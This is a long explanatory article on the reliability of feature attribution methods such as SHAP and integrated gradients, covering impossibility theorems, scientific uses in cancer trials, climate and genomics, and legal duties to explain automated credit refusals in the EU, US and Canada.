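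Günther and colleagues suggest reporting such a limit with the explanation. Their extended gradient includes a radius and a bound on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. It is informative for the class of functions with limited slope, whereas the gradient alone is not. A bank could in principle report this limit, but it is hard to find a bound that is both valid and tight for a large network.

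Some explanations already come with a guarantee of this kind. If software reports the nearest input with the opposite decision, then every closer input gets the same decision as Ana, which is informative for trees of any depth. But practical software searches for a nearby input by rules of thumb and may not find the nearest one. Without the guarantee, the explanation establishes the decision at only one point and is uninformative for deep trees.

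Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of them. Even after the bank had published SHAP scores for 10,000 customers, a deep tree could give any outputs to the next applicants. The proof uses the same tiny boxes, placed to avoid every value those customers have.

### Only for models that are already simple?

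Günther and colleagues present their theorems as one version of a broader conjecture that a model can have useful explanations of this kind at every input only if it is already simple. Ulrike von Luxburg, one of the paper's co-authors, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, and Jessica Hullman (2023) describes the talk's example in *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it*. One can extend Shapley values with scores for pairs of features, then triples and so on, and the extended list exactly recovers the model once it includes the model's largest interactions. But a model with 20 features has more than a million possible combinations, and a list that long is no more readable than the model itself.

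The recovered functions must also be simple. As Ben's case showed, SHAP can give the exact contribution of each part of an additive model at Ana's values without constraining the model's output for Ben.

### Do these results apply to real models?

Both theorems cover every model in a class, including models that no training procedure would produce. For example, a tree with a separate leaf for each of 10,000 customers is a valid decision tree, but nobody would expect a bank to use one. Attributions may be much more reliable for trained models, and defenders of these methods can reasonably argue that nobody requires other tools to work for every conceivable model.

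Günther and colleagues' definition of an informative explanation is particularly strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, not what it makes unlikely. Under this definition, even a list of the model's actual outputs for a million other applicants would be uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. A new applicant would almost never match any of the million, and the tree could place that applicant in a separate region with its own output. Yet anyone would learn a great deal from a million outputs. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave a version based on high probability to future work.

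The same example shows that direct queries, like SHAP, need an assumption about the model to reveal anything beyond the points queried. But a user can choose which points to query, and so can find the exact effect of one particular change without any assumption.

Background knowledge can also make attributions informative. A lender might build a model whose output can only rise, or only fall, as income increases. With a single baseline, the sign of a nonzero income score then reveals the direction, for both SHAP and integrated gradients, as long as the user knows whether the applicant's income is above or below the baseline. If it is above, a positive score means that the output never falls as income rises. If it is below, a negative score means the same. Restricting models in this way violates the first assumption of Bilodeau and colleagues, because it rules out piecewise linear functions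 that bend back, and so excludes g. The gain is modest, because the bank that imposed the constraint probably knew the direction already. The constraint also doesn't help with the spurious-feature task. The model of the bank that ignores income above 1 unit satisfies the constraint, but income still gets a positive score for an applicant with 2 units.

For networks trained without such constraints, the experiments of Bilodeau and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who uses SHAP or integrated gradients to predict local behaviour. The worst-case objection explains why the scores might work on a particular model, but it gives no reason to assume that they do, and checking takes only a few dozen queries per feature.

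### Scores with another purpose

Another reply is that attribution scores shouldn't be expected to predict local behaviour. They divide up the difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline, and for g the feature did account for a rise of 1. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) defend the related view that explanations are statistics that summarize a complicated function, much as an average summarizes a dataset. An average income doesn't show how many people are poor, but economists still find it useful because they know what it measures. Bordt and colleagues complain that research papers rarely explain which human question a given attribution answers.

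If a model ignores a feature, the feature's exact marginal SHAP score is zero. A nonzero score therefore proves that the model uses the feature somewhere, which helps an auditor looking for a forbidden feature. The definition of Günther and colleagues does not count this information, because a model that uses the feature only inside a few tiny boxes can produce the same outputs on almost any sample as one that never uses it. A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature, because the feature's effects can cancel, as in the regression tree of Létoffé and colleagues.

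Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be a useful heuristic for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. An engineer who sees a high score for a patient's record number will investigate and soon find out whether it matters. Günther and colleagues worry more about high-stakes uses, in which people act on a score without checking it. A doctor might take a high score for blood pressure to mean that treating it would lower the predicted risk, which is a claim about the model's output for a different input.

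Researchers can measure whether scores help with a particular job. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves decisions in a specified task. They separate three quantities: the best performance any decision-maker could reach with the explanation, the part of that potential that people's existing decisions don't already capture, and the change in performance when real people receive the explanation. For a loan officer who reviews refusals, the first would show whether the scores contain anything relevant to the review, and the third would show whether officers who see them make fewer mistakes. Scores could satisfy every axiom without helping the officer. They could also help while failing both theorems' tests, for instance if refusals caused by data-entry errors tend to have one very large score.

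## Can scientists rely on feature attributions?

Suppose a climate scientist trains a network to predict rainfall in her region from sea surface temperatures around the world. For one very wet winter, the attribution scores highlight the Indian Ocean. She can use this result in three ways, and the scores must meet a different requirement for each.

She can use the scores to check the model. If a grid point on land gets a high score, she has found a bug, because the file holds a filler value there. For this check, the scores only have to describe the network, and a false alarm wastes an afternoon.

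She can treat the Indian Ocean's influence as a hypothesis and test it in a physical climate simulation. The scores then only need to pick out real influences more often than her other ways of choosing what to test. They can be wrong fairly often, because the simulation determines whether an influence is real.

She can also use the scores to conclude that the Indian Ocean brought the rain. For this, the network must have learned the real relationship, the score must correspond to a defined quantity in the climate, and she must estimate how much the score would change with other data. Caraker and colleagues showed that retraining can change the ranking of correlated features, and neighbouring patches of ocean are strongly correlated. The axioms don't help justify her conclusion, because they relate the scores to a function and not to the world.

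### Dropping entry criteria from cancer trials

In a 2021 *Nature* study, Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to draw conclusions about real patients. A cancer trial admits only patients who meet its eligibility criteria, such as a minimum blood count. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, eight in ten patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer did not qualify for drug trials. Liu and colleagues looked for criteria that trials could drop. Their data covered 61,094 patients, according to *Appendix* (2022), a set of paper summaries from a medical informatics yearbook.

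Their software, Trial Pathfinder, uses medical records to imitate a finished trial. For any set S of criteria, it selects the patients who meet them and estimates a hazard ratio, which is the death rate under the trial's treatment divided by the death rate in the comparison group. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment. The criteria are the players, and the hazard ratio is the value function, so v(S) = HR(S). *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that the software then computes each criterion's Shapley value. These values therefore explain a result for a group of patients, not a prediction for one of them.

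Many common criteria, including limits on laboratory tests, had scores near zero. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only about 30% of the treated patients met the original criteria. Relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* uses this study as its main example of a risky inference. Liu and colleagues wrote that criteria with scores close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio". Bilodeau and colleagues reply that complete and linear scores can't guarantee such a conclusion, which may be no more reliable than random guessing.

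### How far does the objection carry?

The theorem as stated doesn't cover this case, because it assumes features with many possible values, and a criterion has only two, in force or not.

A simpler problem remains, which is that contributions can cancel. Suppose a trial has one criterion about blood tests and one about general fitness, with these made-up hazard ratios:

| Criteria in force | Hazard ratio |
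|---|---|
| none | 0.80 |
| blood test | 0.86 |
| fitness | 0.78 |
| both | 0.72 |

The blood test criterion raises the ratio by 0.06 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.06 when it is added second, so its score is zero. But dropping it from the full trial raises the ratio from 0.72 to 0.78, which makes the treatment look less effective. An analyst can find this effect without Shapley values by comparing the ratio with both criteria to the ratio with fitness alone.

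Cancellation may have been small in the lung cancer data. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* cites a simulation of such trials in which the hazard ratio varied little across combinations of criteria. If no combination changes the ratio much, a criterion with a score of zero can't have large effects that cancel out. The lung cancer study's main result also doesn't depend on interpreting individual scores, because the hazard ratio under the relaxed criteria is calculated from the patients who meet them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct query. Their objection therefore weakens the claim about single criteria but barely affects the claim about the relaxed set.

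### Do the records reproduce the trials?

A harder question is whether hazard ratios from medical records match the results of real trials. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* applied a revised version of the method to nine finished trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. It used two American databases, Flatiron Health with 6,915 patients and Optum with 13,982. The outcome was survival without the disease getting worse.

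All nine trials had favoured the treatment under study. When the researchers applied the trials' criteria to the Flatiron records, the hazard ratio was above 1 in five of the nine. Four of the trials show the range:

| Trial | Ratio in the trial | Ratio in the records, same criteria | Ratio in the records, relaxed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| APOLLO | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| POLLUX | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
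| NIMBUS | 0.48 | 1.22 | 0.91 |
| CASTOR | 0.39 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

The estimates from records are imprecise, and all five ratios above 1 have confidence intervals that include 1. But for CASTOR, the interval from the records (0.69 to 1.71) doesn't overlap the interval from the trial (0.28 to 0.53). The records also had enough information to apply only 18 of CASTOR's 34 criteria. Shapley values divide the hazard ratio that the analyst supplies, so if that ratio is wrong for the trial, computing the scores exactly won't correct it.

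Missing data can also push a score towards zero. About 40% of the Flatiron patients had no recorded value for ECOG status, a standard rating of how well a patient copes with daily life. To avoid losing too many patients, the researchers counted these as eligible. A criterion can't exclude anyone whose value is missing, so it changes the group less than it would in a trial, where doctors measure every patient. ECOG status was still found to be worth keeping in eight of nine trials, but a criterion with a weaker effect could seem to make no difference just because values are missing.

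The revised method deals with some of the uncertainty by recalculating the scores on 1,000 resampled datasets. It recommends dropping a criterion only if its average score is at least −0.01 and it excludes at least 5% of patients. Even so, results for the same trial could differ between the two databases. In Optum, the results for five of eight trials supported admitting patients with earlier heart problems, while the Flatiron results were inconclusive.

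The improvement after relaxing the criteria is probably also overstated. In the Flatiron records, the hazard ratio fell by 0.12 on average and each imitated trial gained 47 patients. But the researchers chose the criteria and measured the improvement in the same records, which favours criteria that happened to do well there. It would be fairer to choose the criteria using half of the records and measure the hazard ratio in the other half.

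A criterion that leaves the hazard ratio unchanged may still matter to patients. *Broadening Eligibility Criteria and Diversity among Patients for Cancer Clinical Trials* found that broader criteria made 78% more patients eligible, but the newly eligible patients had a death rate 1.31 times that of patients who met the strict criteria. A trial with relaxed criteria would therefore probably see more deaths in both arms. This doesn't show that the treatments work less well for the newly eligible patients, because the 1.31 figure compares groups of patients, not treatments.

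### Climate data with known contributions

Researchers can test attributions more directly if they invent the world that the model has to learn. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each. The temperatures are deviations from normal, and neighbouring points are correlated as they are in real observations. The invented regional climate is a sum of 458 separate functions:

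F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function is piecewise linear with five bends and equals zero at the normal temperature. With normal temperatures as the baseline, the true contribution of point i is therefore Cᵢ(xᵢ). A network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained just over 99% of the variation in the rest, compared with 65% for a linear regression.

Mamalakis and colleagues then compared the scores with the true contributions on 100,000 new maps:

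| Method | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|
| gradient | about 0 |
| SmoothGrad | about 0 |
| gradient times input | about 0.8 |
| integrated gradients | about 0.8 |
| setting one point at a time to zero | about 0.8 |

The gradient's result doesn't mean that it is wrong, because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities. Mamalakis and colleagues accept that the gradient may be good at measuring sensitivity. Suppose a point contributes 2x, where x is how many degrees warmer than normal it is. Its gradient is always 2, but its contribution is 2 when it is one degree warmer than normal and −2 when it is one degree colder. Since warm and cold deviations are equally common, gradients and contributions are nearly unrelated across a map.

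Integrated gradients did well partly because of how the test was designed. F has no interactions and the analysts used the right baseline, so both integrated gradients and setting one point at a time to zero return exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) for F.

For the same reason, the correlation of 0.8 is less reassuring than it looks. Integrated gradients would have a correlation of 1 if applied to F itself. Apart from small numerical errors, the shortfall must therefore come from differences between the network and F, even though the network predicts almost perfectly. This is likely because neighbouring points are correlated, so the network can rely on one point where F relies on its neighbour and lose very little accuracy. A scientist with a few decades of real observations would have far fewer than 900,000 maps, so her scores could be much further from the truth.

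Attributions were more accurate when the model predicted better. Mamalakis and colleagues multiplied gradients by inputs for the linear regression, which predicted less well, and the resulting attributions had a correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's prediction back through its layers one by one, gave results that could have misled a scientist about the climate. One common version follows only the positive signals, so every score has the same sign as the prediction. In one example, it showed the whole Atlantic contributing positively when its true contribution was negative. Another version, which keeps the negative signals, gave scores that had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions.

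*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), by the same group, describes a test for image networks. A network decides whether circles or squares cover more of a picture, so pixels in circles count towards one answer and pixels in squares towards the other. Each pixel's true contribution also holds only for a particular baseline, here a blank image.

### Tests in chemistry and genomics

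Kevin McCloskey and colleagues ran a similar test in chemistry in 2019. They invented rules for which molecular fragments make a molecule bind to a protein, labelled molecules by these rules and trained networks on them. Some networks classified every new test molecule correctly even though they had learned spurious patterns. Integrated gradients gave credit to atoms that were irrelevant to the rule, and the researchers used this to design molecules that the networks misclassified. The scores were therefore useful for checking the model, but a chemist who took them as a description of how binding works would have been wrong, even with perfect test accuracy.

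In genomics, attributions have led to a finding that later experiments confirmed. In 2021, Žiga Avsec and colleagues published BPNet, a network that predicts from a DNA sequence where certain proteins bind in mouse stem cells. They used DeepLIFT to score each letter of the DNA and grouped the high-scoring stretches into recurring patterns. The patterns suggested that one protein, Nanog, tends to bind at sites about one turn of the DNA helix apart, and that some proteins help others bind without getting the same help in return. The researchers then used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to change single letters in the cells' DNA, and the results confirmed this one-way help.

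The researchers used the scores to form a hypothesis, but the evidence for it came from the experiment. DeepLIFT doesn't satisfy implementation invariance, which mattered little here because the researchers looked for patterns across many sequences and then tested them in cells. But one success doesn't show how often such hypotheses are confirmed, especially as researchers are less likely to publish the ones that fail.

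### What importance scores can show about data

Without an experiment, a scientist has to draw conclusions about the world from the model. Freiesleben and colleagues explain why this is harder with a neural network than with a traditional model. They imagine a researcher who studies how language and maths skills are related in Portuguese schools. Her linear model predicts a maths grade of 10.46 plus 0.77 for each point a student's Portuguese grade is above average. The 0.77 can be interpreted directly, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the available features lowers the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about students.

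Freiesleben and colleagues propose that she treat the network as a whole and ask it a question about the data. Suppose she wants the average maths grade of students with a Portuguese grade of 15. If the network f returns the true average for every combination of features, then

E[ f(X) | Portuguese = 15 ] = E[ maths grade | Portuguese = 15 ]

So she can average the network's predictions over students with that grade. The left side is the conditional value function with one known feature, and the marginal value function wouldn't answer her question. She also has to estimate the error from the imperfect network and limited data. The result is an association, so it doesn't show that extra Portuguese lessons would raise maths grades.

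A Shapley score averages differences between many such quantities, one for each set of known features, so it doesn't correspond to any question about students as simple as her original one.

In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to importance scores for whole datasets. They ask scientists to decide first which association to study. A doctor might want to know whether a blood marker is related to a disease at all, whether it adds information once all the other markers are known, or whether a cheaper group of markers could replace it. Each of these questions needs a different score.

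Their examples show how a score can mislead. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the outcome is unrelated to both, and the model predicts x₁ − x₂. Every prediction is then zero, and the average squared error is 1. Permutation importance shuffles only x₁, which raises the error to 3. The importance of x₁ is the increase in error, 2, even though x₁ carries no information about the outcome.

Conversely, a feature can have zero importance even though it is related to the outcome. For example, if a feature affects how widely the outcome varies but not its average, the model with the lowest squared error does not use it.

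Ewald and colleagues also note that the usual SHAP summary, which averages scores over a dataset, never uses the true outcomes. A network that had memorized random labels would still get scores that add up to its predictions, and some features would rank above others. Importance measures based on prediction error would at least show that the network cannot predict outcomes in new data. *xplainfi* (2026) presents software for the programming language R that combines feature importance with statistical inference.

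This guidance concerns averages over many cases, so it doesn't support a claim about a single case, such as what caused the rain in one wet winter.

### A ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten things that a study should report whenever it relies on attributions. They offer the list as a proposal and not as an agreed standard. Most of the items would have drawn attention to a problem in the trial studies or the climate test:

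| What to report | Problem it would have shown |
|---|---|
| 1. the model and the output explained | The trial scores explain an estimated ratio for a group, not a patient's outcome. |
| 2. the features and how the scores are displayed | One climate method gives every score the same sign. |
| 3. the baseline | The true climate contributions hold only for a baseline of normal temperatures. |
| 4. the value function | Patients with missing records count as eligible. |
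| 5. the path, or how the software samples coalitions | none |
| 6. which axioms hold | The gradient isn't complete, so it doesn't measure contributions. |
| 7. approximations, random seeds and uncertainty | Some criteria score too close to the cut-off to call. |
| 8. whether the scores change when the model is randomized | none |
| 9. a test of faithfulness or stability | Removing a criterion with a score of zero can change the hazard ratio. |
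| 10. known ways the method can fail | Credit can move between neighbouring patches of ocean. |

Filling in the list takes little work, but a completed list can still be falsely reassuring. One of Sarpong and Commey's examples describes SHAP scores for a credit model, computed with 1,000 reference records, and reports "no sampling error". That is true only for those records. If they are a sample of a larger training set, another 1,000 would give somewhat different scores.

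The larger gap is that none of the ten items requires evidence that the model matches the world. McCloskey's networks could have passed every check, because the scores correctly described networks that were themselves wrong. Sarpong and Commey warn against treating a feature's importance to a model as its importance to the phenomenon, and authors can repeat that warning under the tenth item. But a scientist who wants to infer one from the other needs an outside comparison. The myeloma study provided one by printing each trial's own result next to the ratio from the records. Without it, readers could not have known that CASTOR's 1.08 should have been 0.39.

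## Can feature attributions meet legal duties to explain a decision?

The myeloma researchers could compare their results with finished trials, but Ana has no similar way to check her refusal, so she depends on what the law requires the bank to tell her. She may want to understand the refusal, contest it, or get a different answer next time. A supervisor wants to know whether the bank's whole system works properly. These purposes require different information, and an attribution can serve one but not another.

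### What European law requires

In the leading European case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the information Dun & Bradstreet sent her suggested her credit standing was very good, and it told her only that it had given some of her data "equal weighting". CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with serious effects is based solely on automated processing.

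In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer, CK, has a right to an explanation, mainly so that she can contest the decision. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and why the result differed from the one it had reported to her. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this duty, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. A company that cites trade secrets must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

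Consumers have further rights under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026. These cover any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give the lender their own view and ask it to review the decision.

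Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The right's start date is less clear. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the act's general starting date, but 2 December 2027 for the rules on high-risk systems of this kind. The European Parliament and Council chose the later date in July 2026, in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), partly because technical standards were not ready.

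According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply already. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed part, so a lender could argue that it has no such system until December 2027.

### What lenders owe in the United States and Canada

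Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant reasons. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires those reasons to be specific and to include the main ones. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets this rule in an official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

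The CFPB had also published two circulars on complex models. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it took the position that lenders owe specific reasons however complex their algorithms are. In the second (2023), it told lenders not to rely on the reasons in its sample forms when these didn't accurately describe the real ones. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, a notice from the trade group America's Credit Unions, quotes the bureau as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but deciding not to enforce or rely on the guidance. The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, which has no exception for complex models, so lenders still owe accurate reasons, though they have less official help in working them out.

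Canada's banking supervisor will apply its Guideline E-23, on model risk, to banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. The guideline covers AI models and concerns how institutions document, review and monitor them. It does not give refused applicants a right to an explanation.

None of these rules requires SHAP, integrated gradients or any other particular method.

### One refusal, two main reasons

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or it can make the same comparison with applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark.

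Suppose Ana applies to a second lender, which adds up points for income, debt and years in the job, and accepts anyone with a total of at least 60. She gets 46, so the lender refuses her.

| | Income | Debt | Job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 12 | 20 | 46 |
| average of all applicants | 26 | 20 | 18 | 64 |
| average of those who just passed | 18 | 22 | 21 | 61 |

The main reason for Ana's rejection depends on which applicants she is compared with, even though the lender, the scorecard and her data stay the same. Compared with all applicants, she is 12 points behind on income and 8 on debt, so income is the main reason. Compared with those who just passed, she is 4 points behind on income and 10 on debt, so debt is the main reason.

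These differences are also Ana's marginal Shapley values when each group is used as the background data. In a model that only adds points, a feature's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that feature minus the group's average. For a scorecard, SHAP therefore reproduces the results of the official methods exactly, including where they disagree.

The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either official one. This test is loose because the two official methods can give different main reasons. For a model with interactions, the lender must decide what "the applicant's score" for one factor means, since the model doesn't assign separate points to each factor. Shapley values are one way to define it, but the commentary doesn't specify whether the results would be similar enough.

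In Ana's case the conflict may do little harm, because a notice could list both income and debt under either comparison, and the commentary doesn't require the lender to rank them. The choice of comparison group matters more for a model with 30 features, where the two groups could produce short lists with few factors in common. Retraining the model can also change the top reason, as in the simulated notices of Caraker and colleagues.

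### When a score points to the wrong factor

A US lender's stated reasons must name factors that it actually scored. Conditional Shapley values can credit a feature that the model doesn't use, so a lender that relied on them could name a factor it never considered. Exact marginal Shapley values avoid this problem.

But marginal scores can also leave out a factor that settled the decision. Suppose another lender's model returns these probabilities of repayment, the four kinds of applicant are equally common, and the lender refuses anyone below 0.5:

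| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| no bankruptcy | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| bankruptcy | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A model's average output is 0.4, and an applicant with a bankruptcy and high debt gets 0.3. The bankruptcy lowers the expected output by 0.1 if it becomes known before the debt and raises it by 0.1 if it becomes known after. These two effects average to zero, so the bankruptcy scores zero and the debt gets the whole −0.1 difference.

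A notice based on these scores would name only debt. Yet this lender refuses everyone with a bankruptcy, so the applicant could pay off the debt and still be turned down. The CFPB's commentary requires lenders to disclose any factor that leads to automatic denial, and gives bankruptcy as an example. A lender can deal with this by checking for such factors before computing any scores. That is easy in a table with four entries, but much harder in a large network, where a combination of features may guarantee refusal even though nobody wrote that rule.

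### Do scores describe the procedure actually applied?

The European duty requires more than a list of factors. For Ana's scorecard, the points are the procedure, and the lender can explain them in a sentence or two. It is less clear that Shapley values describe a complex model's procedure, because they average the model's outputs for many hypothetical applicants, and scoring Ana involved none of those outputs.

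The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a full account of the computation as too complicated, so defenders of feature attributions can fairly argue that a company has to summarize and that scores computed from the real model are one kind of summary. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also describes the duty as covering how a company used the person's data as well as which data it used, and attributions are directly relevant to that.

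Even so, the scores leave out the pass mark, which Ana needs to know. Measured against all applicants, they sum to −18, the gap between her 46 points and the average of 64. But the lender refused her because she was 14 points short of the pass mark, and an applicant with 62 points would get the loan despite also being below average. Comparing her with people who just passed fits the question better, since those scores sum to −15, close to her shortfall. A good explanation would also state the pass mark and name the comparison group, because "−12 for income" has no clear meaning without that group.

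Ulrike von Luxburg, who helped prove that a single attribution may reveal nothing about a complex model's other predictions, suggests supplementing attribution scores with "concrete, valid interpretations". She makes the suggestion in the abstract for a talk scheduled for 9 December at NeurIPS 2026, where she argues that legal explanations have to be reliable and not merely plausible. Ana, for example, might be told that no reduction in her debt would have been enough by itself to change the decision, which she could rely on without knowing what a Shapley value is.

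The proposal seems sound, but most of the work is checking that each added sentence is true. The lender can check a statement about a scorecard with simple arithmetic, but for a complex model it has to query the model over the whole range the statement covers, or prove a limit on how much the output can change. Once checked, the added sentence may be more useful to Ana than the scores it accompanies.

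### Getting a different answer next time

Ana needs 14 more points. Suppose the scorecard gives at most 24 points for debt. If she paid off all her debt, she would gain 12 points and reach 58, so the lender would still refuse her. A notice naming debt as the main reason would be accurate under one of the CFPB's own methods but a poor guide to what she should do.

A rise in income worth 14 points would be enough, and so would a smaller rise combined with paying off part of the debt. The lender can find such changes by entering different values into the model. This is close to the European Court's suggestion that CK could learn how far different data would have changed the result. Shapley values don't provide this information, whichever comparison group the lender chooses.

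US law doesn't require lenders to tell applicants what would have changed the decision either. A lender may cite "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long, so the lender doesn't have to state how many more years would have been enough. The European Court mentioned showing how different data would have changed the result as one way to explain a profile, but it didn't entitle applicants to be told how to get approved.

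### Contesting the refusal

Someone who wants to qualify for a loan next time accepts that the refusal was correct, while someone who contests it believes the lender got it wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that these two goals need different evidence, and that popular explanation methods provide too little evidence for a challenge.

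On one view, an explanation can reveal an error by conflicting with common sense. Suppose LIME's linear fit shows Ana's chances falling by 0.02 for each extra €1,000 of income, but in reality a higher income never makes repayment less likely for people like her. Does this prove the model is wrong?

LIME's falling line shows that the model is wrong near Ana if the line fits the model closely enough. If LIME samples incomes with a standard deviation of €2,000, the income part of its line has a standard deviation of 0.04. For a model whose output never falls as income rises, the closest possible match to that line is a flat one, which has a root-mean-square error of 0.04. If LIME's error is smaller than that, the model's output must fall with income somewhere near Ana, and its probabilities must be wrong there.

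But the model can be wrong somewhere near Ana without being wrong about Ana herself. It could overstate the chances of people who earn slightly less and be exactly right about her. Most models make errors somewhere, so the lender has little reason to reverse her refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for two other kinds of explanation: the nearest applicant with the opposite decision, and rules that list sufficient conditions for a decision. They expect even less from a variant of Shapley values that compares an applicant with accepted ones, because it relies heavily on the model's output for inputs far from the applicant.

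They propose that applicants use other evidence, the simplest being a mistake in the data. Suppose the lender left out Ana's second job, and her true income would earn 30 points instead of 14. Her total would be 62, and the lender could hardly defend the refusal without doubting its own scorecard. An attribution can help her find this mistake by pointing her to income, although the comparison with those who just passed would have pointed her to her debts first. The GDPR separately entitles her to see the data, so she doesn't need the scores to find out what the lender recorded.

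Ana could also present evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Attribution methods can't score a feature that isn't in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the lender predicts as well as possible from whatever evidence it has. In practice, no lender has a model that covers every document an applicant might bring, so a person has to judge how much the new evidence should count.

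Their remaining proposal, that lenders report how often equally good models would have decided differently, is more open to question. Suppose 10 out of 25 such models would have accepted Ana. If her data warrant a loan, the 15 that refuse her are wrong; otherwise, the 10 that accept her are wrong. So at least 40% of the models are wrong about her.

That does not mean the refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. If her data don't warrant a loan, the lender's model is one of the 15 that gave the correct result. The split shows that the decision depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, which is a good reason for a person to review the case. It is a weaker reason to reverse the decision than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest by listing it among the evidence that can warrant reversal.

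They also conclude that such explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. That goes beyond the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. The Court tied the explanation to the right to contest the decision, but it did not require the explanation to prove the decision wrong. An explanation can help Ana by showing her where to look, and she can then use her rights to see her data and to have a person review the decision. The conclusion is stronger against a lender that sends a list of scores and gives her no way to check the data or be heard.

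*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) makes a related argument for letting people test a system with altered inputs before they go to court. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. People who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 cases, while those who got none won 1 of 11.

We can't infer much from the gap about what access to evidence would achieve. Stewart warns that it almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and which plaintiffs obtain evidence. The coding is also a problem, because one person did all of it and counted borderline cases as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims, which plaintiffs with a strong case are more likely to be able to do. Ana's missing second job better supports the argument for access, because a single query with the right income would settle the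 matter.

### Supervision and the case for a fixed method

In 2022, Bordt, Finck and colleagues distinguished cooperative uses of explanations, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, in which the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. A lender that can choose among several defensible methods and settings can shape the explanation it gives. According to Günther and colleagues' summary, the paper finds that explanations of this kind do not serve their purpose in many legal contexts.

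A lender can partly address this problem by choosing one method in advance, documenting it and using it for everyone. If the lender always compares applicants with those who narrowly passed, Ana's reasons are comparable with another applicant's, and nobody can pick the comparison group after seeing her file. The European Parliament and Council directive already requires lenders to document their procedures for assessing credit, and a lender could include its method for choosing reasons in the same records.

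There is also evidence that some tools are good enough for a notice. Working with Stanford researchers, the US research organisation FinRegLab tested explanation tools on lending models and reported that some reliably identified features that drove a model's decisions, although no tool was best for every task. This supports using a tool that the lender has tested on its own model, but not assuming that any method is reliable because of its axioms. Identifying important features is also easier than telling an applicant how to qualify.

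The documentation must be detailed to be useful. "We use SHAP" doesn't specify the value function, the comparison group, the number of background records or the version of the model. Hwang and colleagues found that even two runs of the same software on the same model can give different top reasons. A supervisor could reproduce the lender's list if the exact records and random seed were on file, but that wouldn't make it a good account of the refusal. The lender would also need to show that a larger sample gives the same reasons.

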